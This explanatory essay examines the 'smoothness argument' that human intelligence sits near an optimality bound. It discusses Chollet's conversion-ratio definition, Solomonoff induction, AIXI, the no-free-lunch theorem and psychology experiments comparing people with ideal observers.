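# The smoothness argument: is human intelligence near a ceiling?

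## What does the smoothness argument claim?

In the debate over how capable artificial intelligence can become, the smoothness argument claims that intelligence has a limit, that people are already close to it, and that machines therefore cannot greatly exceed people in intelligence. The name comes from a comparison with polishing a ball. The first hours of polishing change a rough ball a great deal, but once the ball is nearly perfect, more polishing changes little, and no amount can make it better than perfect.

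François Chollet gave the argument its current form in posts on X in March 2026. Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used deep learning library, and co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of machine intelligence. He objected to the habit of treating intelligence as a number with no upper limit, like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He said that increasing it is more like "making the ball rounder" than "making the tower taller", and that at some point the ball is "already pretty damn spherical". Towell quotes the passage in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, an April 2026 article on the programmers' site DEV Community, and disagrees with most of it.

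### The tower and the ball

Someone might picture intelligence as being like the height of a tower, with no built-in maximum. The hundredth storey adds as much height as the first, and although a builder may run out of steel, the idea of a tower sets no limit on the number of storeys. On this view, a great physicist is a few storeys above an average person, and there is no reason a machine could not add a thousand more.

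The goal of polishing a ball is a perfect sphere, which geometry defines in advance. Suppose the worst bump rises one millimetre above that sphere, and each day's polishing halves it. The first day removes half a millimetre and the second a quarter. All later days combined can remove only the remaining quarter. A polisher with unlimited time and skill can therefore improve on a good polisher's work only by removing what the good one left.

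"Smoother" and "rounder" are interchangeable in this argument, because both imply that a perfect state exists and that the distance to it is shrinking. An egg can be smooth without being round, but that difference doesn't affect the argument.

Few people defend the IQ of 10,000. Towell agrees with Chollet that the number is meaningless, and *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) explains why. An IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100. The scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. IQ tests assume a bell curve, usually with a standard deviation of 15 points, so only about one person in 10<sup>40</sup> would score 300 or higher. A score of 10,000 would be a rank within a population too large to ever exist.

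A reader can agree with Chollet that intelligence is not like the height of a tower and still have no reason to think that people are near a ceiling. Chollet's alternative, the roundness of a ball, is still a single quantity, but unlike height it has a maximum. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also argue against a single line from less to more intelligence. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others. If they are right, there may be no single quantity for people to be near the limit of, and the question has to be asked separately for each kind of task.

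### Skill, intelligence and headroom

The argument depends largely on an unusual definition of intelligence. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system gains skills it lacks, and distinguishes this from skill, or how well the system performs a task now. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* page describes intelligence as "the efficiency of skill-acquisition on unknown tasks".

Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after five hands and the other after five hundred. By the end of the month they are equally skilled, but the quick learner has shown more intelligence, unless that player already knew a similar game. A measure of intelligence therefore has to count what a learner starts with as well as its experience. The conversion ratio is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019)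 developed this idea into a formal definition. The optimality bound is the highest conversion ratio that any system could reach on a given range of tasks.

A chess program can therefore beat every living person and still count as unintelligent, if it needed millions of games to get there and cannot then learn anything else. So a machine overtaking people at some task does not directly test the smoothness argument, which also depends on how much experience the machine needed.

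"General intelligence" is a looser term. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give one common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do everything a human can do, then ask whether humans are general at all. Chollet judges generality by the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, not by a list of human accomplishments.

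A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, whatever the source of its performance. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a bright student, but worked a thousand times faster and forgot nothing, might well qualify. The smoothness argument needs a separate way to deal with such a machine.

Finally, headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child never loses and no machine can do better than draw against a careful opponent. There is a great deal of headroom in multiplying twenty-digit numbers quickly. The smoothness argument is that intelligence itself has little headroom.

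### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises.

1. Intelligence is a conversion ratio: how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.
2. The ratio has an optimality bound, which no system can pass.
3. People are near that bound.
4. The other advantages of machines, such as speed and memory, are not intelligence, and people can mostly obtain them through tools.

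The conclusion is that machines cannot greatly exceed people in intelligence, and that even a very advanced AI would not far surpass people with good tools.

Chollet states the first two premises outright. He only implies that people are near the bound, by conceding that smart people are not quite at the bound yet as individuals. That implication depends on the word "quite", which Chollet does not quantify. Towell reads him as saying that human intelligence is already close to the theoretical optimum.

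The words "as individuals" also matter, because they allow that groups of people, with their libraries and instruments, could come closer than any one person does. Chollet had made a related argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a long rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

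Towell's larger concession is that machines will have many advantages besides intelligence, chiefly because they lack the bottlenecks of a biological brain. They can process information faster and recall it perfectly, and they have no fixed limit on working memory, the set of things a mind can consider at once. He answers that these advantages are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", and gives calculators, databases and notebooks as examples.

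The word "mostly" in premise 4 allows for exceptions, and Towell points to one. A notebook can store five hundred quantities, but it doesn't enable anyone to see how all of them bear on one another at once. Premise 4 still holds if such exceptions are few or unimportant. But if they include much of science, machines could leave people far behind without beating them by much on the conversion ratio. The argument would then be true of "intelligence" in Chollet's sense, but it wouldn't reassure anyone.

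### A limit, a position and a value

Chollet says that near the optimum, "any improvement is marginal". This statement relies on three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

Intelligence could have a limit without people being near it. The speed of light limits how fast anyone can run, but it is about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres a second. The same reasoning applies to the conversion ratio. If the bound is 1 and the human ratio is *h*, the best possible machine exceeds people by a factor of 1/*h*. If *h* is 0.95, the factor is about 1.05, and people are close to the bound, as the smoothness argument claims. If *h* is 0.05, the factor is 20. Both figures are compatible with an optimality bound, so proving that the bound exists would not help settle the dispute about superintelligence.

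The claim that people are near the limit is about *h*, and only measurement or a strong theoretical reason could support it. Its truth also depends on which tasks are in the range. People might be close to the limit in learning to read faces or handle tools, but far below it in learning to predict the behaviour of large molecules.

The claim that further gains in intelligence are worth little is about the world in which the intelligence is used. A runner who is one per cent faster than the others in a 100-metre final finishes about a metre ahead and wins the gold medal every time, whereas someone who carries water from a well one per cent faster brings about one per cent more water. Someone who accepts that intelligence has a limit and that humans are near it can therefore still expect machines to win wherever the prize goes to the best. The word "marginal" obscures this because it can mean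 small in amount or small in importance.

The conclusion depends on all three claims. If there is no limit, people cannot be near it. If people are far from the limit, machines could surpass them by a wide margin. And if the last few per cent are worth a great deal, a machine that is only slightly more intelligent may still achieve far more than people do, which is the possibility most people have in mind when they ask about superintelligence.

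### What the argument does not claim

Chollet expects human-level AI around 2030. He expects machines to keep improving until they learn about as efficiently as people do, and to gain little more efficiency after that, even if they become faster or more numerous.

Some people in the industry think AI has already reached the human level. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The smoothness argument concerns what lies above the human level, so the date AI reaches that level matters less to it than it may seem. Huang and Chollet could disagree about the date and still agree about what comes above that level.

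The argument is about an optimality bound, not obstacles to building AI. The blog post *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) collects several reasons people give for expecting a plateau near the human level, including the limits of simply making models larger and shortages of energy and data. Better methods or more power stations might remove such obstacles, but an optimality bound would hold for any machine anyone could build.

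The same post calls it anthropocentric to count on a plateau. The charge has some weight here, because it would be a strange coincidence if the maximum lay just above the intelligence of the species doing the measuring. A defender of the smoothness argument can reply that when returns shrink as quickly as they do in polishing, any learner that has been improving for long enough will end up close to the maximum, so no coincidence is required. But that reply assumes that returns began to shrink before evolution had produced today's human intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

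### Why forecasters care, and what would count against it

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a forecast common among people who work on AI safety that AI will soon automate the work of building better AI, and that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people. If there is little room for intelligence to increase beyond the human level, the loop may well start but produce only small gains. Governments and companies would then have less reason to slow AI development to prevent a runaway. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the proposal to slow development for this reason now dominates discussion of AI safety in San Francisco.

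Each premise is open to a different kind of evidence. Premise 1 is a definition, so no observation can refute it, but events could make it useless. If machines learned inefficiently, from far more experience than any person gets, and still outdid people at nearly everything, including work nobody trained them for, the conversion ratio would no longer measure what forecasters worry about. The strongest evidence against the optimality bound would probably be a mathematical result showing that learners can keep raising their ratio without end on a fixed range of tasks.

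Premise 3, the claim that people are near the bound, is the one that experiments could most easily undermine. Strong evidence against it would be a machine that learned many unfamiliar tasks from a small fraction of the experience that the best people need, with its built-in knowledge counted fairly. Some relevant evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments in which players must work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It also used fewer actions than the median human. However, the median human is some way below the best, and the count of actions excludes everything Astra took in during training, so the result is evidence against premise 3 but does not refute it.

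Evidence about speed and memory could come from a problem that people failed to solve with every tool and plenty of time, but that a machine solved because it could consider more at once. Towell proposes protein folding, where the program AlphaFold predicted structures that biologists had failed to work out for decades. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built. Whether that answer works depends on how much of the thinking a tool can do before it is no longer fair to credit the result to the person using it.

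## Does intelligence have an upper limit?

Suppose one player thinks of a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. A good method is to ask whether the number is above 500, then halve the remaining range with each further question. No strategy can guarantee success in fewer than ten questions, because nine can produce at most 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 different patterns of answers, too few to tell 1,000 numbers apart. Ten questions can produce 1,024 patterns, which is enough.

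Someone who needs twelve questions is already close to perfect play. A genius might need two fewer, but could not guarantee an answer in five. Five questions allow only 32 patterns of yes-or-no answers, so even the best player would name the right number about 3% of the time. The smoothness argument is clearly right about this game, because there is a limit for any mind or machine and a sensible adult is near it.

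But ten questions is the limit only for a particular task, particular prior knowledge and a particular kind of evidence. If the questioner knows that the other player always picks a perfect square, only 31 numbers are possible and five questions are enough. If each answer can take three values instead of two, seven questions can replace ten. Premise 2 of the smoothness argument, that the conversion ratio has an optimality bound, amounts to the claim that the same kind of counting works for learning in general.

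### Chollet's formula

Chollet turned the conversion ratio into a formula in 2019. He measures information by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

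In his scheme, a learner trains on a task and then produces a program for doing it. With some subscripts left out, the learner's intelligence is

*I* = Avg<sub>*T*</sub> [ *ω<sub>T</sub>* · *θ<sub>T</sub>* · Σ<sub>*C*</sub> Pr(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The terms have these meanings:

- *T* is a task, and Avg is the average over every task in the chosen range, which Chollet calls the scope.
- *θ<sub>T</sub>* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω<sub>T</sub>* is the value that the person setting the test places on solving it.
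- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to the required skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets a lower score.
- *GD* is generalization difficulty, the fraction of the solution that neither the learner's starting state nor the simplest perfect answer to the training examples would supply.
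- *P* stands for priors, the fraction of the solution already present in the learner before training.
- *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information that the learner receives in training, again as a fraction of the solution.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is labeled "true", so the rule fails. A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, though its program would have been longer. The task therefore has some generalization difficulty. If the shortest rule from training had also worked on the new point, the difficulty would have been zero, and so would the score for learning the task.

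Experience (*E*) counts only what is new to the learner. If a fast learner picks up everything in the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the other ninety add nothing to its *E*, while all hundred add to the *E* of a slow learner that needs them. Suppose a task has a generalization difficulty (*GD*) of 0.6 and both learners begin with *P* = 0.2. If *E* is 0.8 for the fast learner and 2.8 for the slow one, *GD* / (*P* + *E*) is 0.6 for the fast learner and 0.2 for the slow one.

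Chollet's 2019 paper does not state an upper bound on intelligence. He defines the highest skill any program could reach on a task, but that is a limit on skill. He also writes that there is "no *a priori* reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound", and that people may one day build systems that generalize better than humans do. The optimality bound in his 2026 posts is therefore an addition to the formula.

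A rough bound follows from his definitions, by the same counting as in the number game. If a learner ends up with the shortest solution to a task, the information in that solution must have come from the learner's starting state or its training. *P* and *E* measure these two contributions, so they add up to at least about 1. *GD* is never more than 1, so the fraction can't be much above 1 either. In the example, 0.6 is about the best score any learner could get.

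The argument has gaps because the definitions measure everything against the shortest solution, but a learner might reach a longer one or find a solution by luck. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) points out that Chollet proves no theorems about his formula. An optimality bound is plausible on this definition, but nobody has derived it rigorously.

### The ideal learner

Around 1960 Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, devised a general method for predicting any sequence of symbols. This method, Solomonoff induction, is the standard model of an ideal learner, a theoretical system that extracts all the information in its evidence.

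A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and Solomonoff's method makes that preference exact.

The ideal learner begins with every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is generating the sequence. A program that is *n* bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. Whenever a new symbol appears, the learner discards every program that would have printed something else. To predict the next symbol, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that continue one way with the total weight of those that continue another. In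 symbols, the probability of seeing a string *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−length(*p*)</sup>

where the sum covers the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, without counting the same program again when someone adds useless bits to its end. The probability that *b* comes next is *M*(*xb*) / *M*(*x*).

Rathmanner and Hutter explain how few mistakes such a learner makes in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Take a sequence that follows a fixed rule, and let the error at each step be the probability that the learner gave to the wrong symbols. Then

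Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (1 − *M*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub><*t*</sub>)) ≤ *K*(*x*) ln 2

The left side adds up the errors at every step *t*, forever. On the right, *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the whole sequence, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the errors add up to no more than about 69, so the learner can put half or more of its confidence on a wrong symbol at most 138 times.

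Some sequences involve chance, and no learner can reliably predict a fair coin. So the ideal learner should be compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities from the start, which Hutter calls informed prediction in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between the ideal learner's probabilities and the true ones also have a finite total. This total error comes from not knowing the true probabilities at the start, and it is roughly the number of bits needed to describe them.

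No predictor can do much better overall. Ten binary symbols can form 1,024 patterns, and every predictor gets an average of five symbols wrong across them. As in the number game, resolving ten bits of ignorance takes roughly ten bits of evidence.

The guarantee is weaker when only part of a sequence is predictable, as is usual outside mathematics. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) studied sequences in which every symbol appears twice, so the second copy is always predictable even if the first is not. The ideal learner's errors on the second copies shrink towards zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that this can happen so slowly that the errors add up to infinity. The total is finite if each error is first raised to any power above 1. So even the ideal learner can be slow to learn an obvious pattern when it is mixed with symbols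 that follow no pattern.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Prediction is only part of intelligence, because an intelligent agent also has to act. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give that definition a formula too:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>*

Here *π* is an agent and *μ* is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a whole world, that a computer could simulate. *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards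 over all such environments.

The formula favours breadth. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. The simple agent gets the higher score because it does a little better than chance in almost every environment, while Deep Blue is superb in one complicated environment and useless in the rest.

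Legg and Hutter define the upper bound on universal intelligence as the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives simpler ones more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. Before each move, it evaluates every possible future under every course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

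AIXI ranks first by construction, because it maximizes the same sum that the formula uses to rank agents. The definition also guarantees an upper limit on scores, because rewards cannot exceed 1 and the weights have a finite total. Premise 2 is therefore true on this definition, but this does not tell us where people stand. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well people would do in complex environments, since much of the brain is specialized for handling human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

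### A limit that no machine can reach

Nobody can build AIXI or a perfect Solomonoff predictor. A computer would have to run every program to find out which ones print a given string, but some programs run forever, and there is no general way to determine whether a program that is still running will ever print the next symbol. A computer can improve its estimate of *M*(*x*) indefinitely, but it can never determine how close the estimate is.

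This does not by itself refute premise 2, because an unreachable limit is still a limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's first moves in a stored table. The table must be long enough that later rewards barely affect the score, which is possible because their version of the measure gives distant rewards less and less weight.

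If the world can respond in ten ways at each step, a lookup table for a hundred steps needs up to 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and nobody knows how to work out what to put in them. An agent with such a table would score near the top on Legg and Hutter's measure but almost nothing on Chollet's, because all its success comes from priors. Being near the upper limit under one definition of intelligence is therefore not evidence of being near it under another.

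There is also no single best predictor among machines that people could build. Given any predictor that runs on a computer, someone can write a short program that runs it and prints the opposite of each forecast. The predictor will be wrong about that sequence every time. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that for any chosen level of complexity, some predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, but that if the level is high, the predictor must itself be very complex. This holds even with unlimited computing time and data.

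Builders can always extend the range of sequences their machines can learn, which is like adding storeys to Chollet's tower. The optimality bound applies only to a fixed range of tasks.

The ideal learner also needs no time or computing power to think. Suppose someone knows that a particular 600-digit number is the product of two primes. This information determines the primes, so an ideal learner needs no further evidence, but a real computer might run for years without finding them. Chollet's formula likewise measures information and leaves out the resources used in thinking. He lists computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include.

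Adding a computing budget to the definition produces a different bound. Each budget has a best possible program, but a larger budget allows a better one. Both bounds are a problem for the smoothness argument. Without a computing budget, the bound is the ideal learner's, and people are far below it on every problem they cannot work out even though the answer follows from what they already know. With a budget, engineers can raise the bound by giving a machine far more computation than a brain has.

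### The choice of reference machine

All these formulas measure simplicity by the length of a program, which depends on the programming language. Theorists call the chosen language, or the computer that runs it, the reference machine. The choice has only a limited effect on prediction. A program in one language will run in another if a translator is included, so changing the language changes the complexity of any data by at most the length of the translator, however long the data are.

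But that fixed amount can be large. Gurevich gives a case in which Chollet's generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language that adds a million to every complexity, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that needs almost no generalization appears to depend almost entirely on it. Gurevich allows that one could choose a language with little built-in information, but adds that no computer could calculate the complexities even then. He treats the mathematics as an inspiration for Chollet's approach rather than its foundation. Chollet proposed the ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, as a practical test.

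Agents that act are in a worse position than predictors. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives AIXI the dogmatic belief that any departure from a certain policy leads to a world with no reward, forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it brings even modest rewards, so it never gets evidence that the belief is false. If the policy is to predict every third symbol correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI is right a third of the time, although it is supposed to be a perfect agent and tossing a coin would be right half the time.

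The intelligence scale itself also depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it scores very close to the maximum. They also show how to choose a machine on which an AIXI built for a different machine scores close to zero. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. If human behaviour is computable, the theorem also applies to people, so they score close to the maximum on some reference machine, and a machine chosen in the same way as the one that gives AIXI a low score would put them near the minimum.

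Nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural machine, although Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural and a reasonable defender of universal intelligence would exclude them. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to rank machines by how easily each simulates the others and found that no stable ranking exists. Deliberate exploration makes agents better and harder to trap, but it doesn't settle which machine to use for measuring intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to how likely each seems, and acts as if it were true.

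The choice of language can add a few thousand bits to a description, which hardly matters for long streams of data. But the smoothness argument is about how quickly a mind learns an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples. The solution to such a task may take only a few hundred bits to write down, so the bits added by the choice of language can outnumber those in the solution.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

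Chollet had made a more sweeping mathematical argument in his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion. The no-free-lunch theorem, he wrote, shows that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concluded that general intelligence does not exist and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

A simple example shows why the theorem is true. If three coin tosses are equally likely to produce any of the eight possible sequences, and the first two tosses were heads, two sequences remain. One ends in heads and the other in tails, so every method of predicting the third toss is right half the time. The same holds for sequences of any length. Averaged over every logically possible world, a physicist or a supercomputer would predict no better than someone guessing by coin toss.

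In the reply that MIRI published, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it bears on AI. The average includes vastly more worlds without order than with it, and people live in a world with order. Someone who believed that every sequence was equally likely would still give even odds on the next toss after seeing a thousand heads in a row. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called it "not a promising sign" when people cite the theorem to show limits on AI.

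Yudkowsky then ranks some methods of prediction by how many kinds of orderly world they can handle. The narrowest method always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at one half and can learn the bias of any coin, but it cannot learn the pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which a person soon notices. A Solomonoff predictor would find any pattern that a short enough program could produce. None of these methods has to do much worse than guessing if the world is random.

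The reply refutes the claim that general intelligence is impossible. If the theorem set the relevant limit, people would be at the ceiling, but so would everything else. In 2019, Chollet himself drew a milder conclusion from the theorem, that a learner has to make assumptions. He attributed people's ability to learn quickly to the assumptions they are born with.

Yudkowsky's example also gives some support to the case for a ceiling. A predictor that knows from the start that the coin lands heads 73% of the time beats Laplace's rule, but only slightly, and the advantage almost disappears after a couple of hundred tosses. Within one simple kind of problem, returns shrink as they do in polishing. The large gains in his ranking come from handling new kinds of problem. His Solomonoff predictor shows that it is possible in principle to handle more kinds than people can, but no one can build it,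 so it doesn't show how far a real machine could improve on people.

### One ball or many

Some critics think it makes no sense to look for an upper limit on intelligence, because intelligence is not a single quantity. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this case in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Yet Kelly had to set aside this argument when he asked, in the same essay, why the limit of intelligence should be far above people and whether people might already be at the maximum.

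Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection more carefully. To give a mind one overall score, someone must list all the types of task, decide how much each matters and combine the results. A system might score 3.56 for intelligence under one model but get a very different score under an equally plausible one. They compare the usual picture of AI progress to climbing a mountain, where every route to the top passes the three-quarter mark, but argue that for intelligence "there is no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark".

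Chollet's 2019 paper contains good evidence for this view. People quickly find a route close to the shortest through a small set of points on a map, probably because their brains evolved for navigation in two dimensions. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and helpless with four-dimensional ones. Chollet concluded at the time that intelligence has to be measured over a stated range of tasks, and he rejected Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale.

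If intelligence consists of many abilities, each with its own limit, the claim that people are near the ceiling is weakened as much as the claim that machines will far surpass them. Suppose that people reach 90% of the best possible performance on one task and 10% on another. Giving the first task nine times the weight of the second puts people at 82% of the maximum overall, while reversing the weights puts them at 18%. Neither weighting is wrong, so "near the ceiling" and "far below it" are both fair descriptions.

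Some comparisons don't depend on how tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. A machine that greatly outdid people at nearly every task would be a superintelligence on any weighting, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely. People would be near the ceiling on any weighting if they were near it on every task, but the longest-route puzzle shows that there is at least one task where they aren't.

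### What is left of the two premises

Premise 1 holds up as one useful definition of intelligence among several. Chollet wrote in 2019 that many definitions may be valid and that he did not intend his as the one true definition. His definition ignores the resources that thinking uses, and someone has to choose the tasks, the values and the programming language before it yields a number.

Premise 2 is right in a narrower form than Chollet gave it. For a fixed range of tasks, stock of prior knowledge and computing budget, some performance is the best possible. Because this bound depends on those terms, "intelligence has an optimality bound" is incomplete without them, just as "the journey has a shortest time" is incomplete without a destination and a means of transport. In the number game, everyone knows the terms, and the best possible performance is ten questions. Nobody has set comparable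 terms for scientific research or running a company, so nobody can yet say what the best possible performance would be.

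## How close do people come to an ideal learner?

Psychologists can calculate the best possible performance on a small laboratory task because they choose the evidence, the possible answers and how often each answer is right. They have compared people with such optima since the 1940s. The results, which range from almost perfect to about 3%, are the most direct evidence on premise 3, the claim that people are near the optimality bound.

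### The ideal-observer method

Psychologists call the calculated optimum an ideal observer. *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) used one to study how well people recognise simple shapes.

1. Specify the task completely. Tjan and colleagues made 32 images, showing a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid from eight viewpoints each. On every trial they picked one at random and covered it with visual noise, like the static on an old television. The volunteer had to name the object.
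2. Work out the best use of the evidence. The ideal observer compares the noisy picture with all 32 clean images and calculates how likely each one is to have produced it. It adds up the eight probabilities for each object and names the object with the highest total. No other method makes fewer errors on average.
3. Find how strong the image must be for the person to reach a set level of accuracy, and do the same for the ideal observer.
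4. Divide the signal energy that the ideal observer needs by the energy that the person needs. The result is the person's efficiency.

An efficiency of 10% means, roughly, that the ideal observer could do as well as the person with only a tenth of the picture. For the four objects, Tjan and colleagues measured efficiencies of 3% to 8%. People do better with letters, for which earlier researchers had reported efficiencies of up to 42%. In *Preneural limitations on letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (2002), the ideal observer's acuity (sharpness of sight) for letters was about seven times better than people's at the centre of gaze, and 50 times better at 20 degrees to the side.

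These efficiencies measure how much of the available evidence people use. They are not conversion ratios, because the volunteers already knew the objects and had nothing to learn. Ignoring some of the evidence matters a great deal when evidence is scarce, but it seldom matters in good light, when an object supplies far more evidence than anyone needs to recognise it.

### Sight and touch

The best-known result in favour of human optimality comes from Ernst and Banks (2002), who studied how people judge the height of a bar that they can both see and feel. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error. The best way to combine two such estimates is to take a weighted average that gives more weight to the more reliable one:

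*S* = *w<sub>V</sub>S<sub>V</sub>* + *w<sub>T</sub>S<sub>T</sub>*, where *w<sub>V</sub>* = (1/*σ<sub>V</sub>*<sup>2</sup>) / (1/*σ<sub>V</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + 1/*σ<sub>T</sub>*<sup>2</sup>)

*S<sub>V</sub>* and *S<sub>T</sub>* are the estimates from vision and touch, and *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of each estimate, which measures how widely it scatters. The weight for touch, *w<sub>T</sub>*, is 1 − *w<sub>V</sub>*.

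Suppose the estimate of the bar's size from vision is 56 mm, with a variance of 1, and the estimate from touch is 51 mm, with a variance of 4. Vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 mm. Its variance is (1 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.8, lower than that of either sense alone, so adding a less reliable source still improves the estimate.

Ernst and Banks first measured how finely four volunteers could tell heights apart by sight alone and by touch alone. They made vision less reliable in stages by scattering the dots that formed the picture. Then the volunteers saw and felt a bar at the same time, while the researchers secretly made its seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. The formula predicted how much each sense would influence the combined judgment, and how precise that judgment would be. The volunteers closely matched both predictions,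 although they got no feedback and had only a second with each bar.

The volunteers in this experiment looked optimal because the ideal observer had to use their own blurred estimates. Someone with sharper eyes or more sensitive fingers would judge the bar better and could be just as "optimal". Tjan and colleagues' ideal observer worked from the picture itself, so any information people lost between the screen and their answer counted against them. *The Bayesian boom* describes how researchers refine ideal observers by building human limits into them, which brings the ideal's performance closer to people's. This is a good way to learn how the brain works, but it cannot show that people are near a bound that applies to machines, which need not share those limits.

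### Guessing how long things last

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested something closer to ordinary thought. They asked two groups of undergraduates, of 208 and 142, to predict a total from a single number, such as how much a film will take altogether if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a man will live if he is now 18.

The best answer depends on how such totals are distributed. Most men live to about 75, so that is a sensible guess for a man of 18 or 39, while a man of 96 will probably not live much longer. Film takings have no typical size, because most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The best guess for a film's total is about one and a half times its takings so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real figures, including 5,302 film grosses and 1,000 poem lengths, and calculated the best predictions with Bayes's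 rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the optimum for life spans, film takings, the lengths of films and poems, and terms in the US Congress, and close to it for the baking times of cakes. The students overestimated the reigns of pharaohs because they thought a typical reign lasted about 30 years, well above the true figure.

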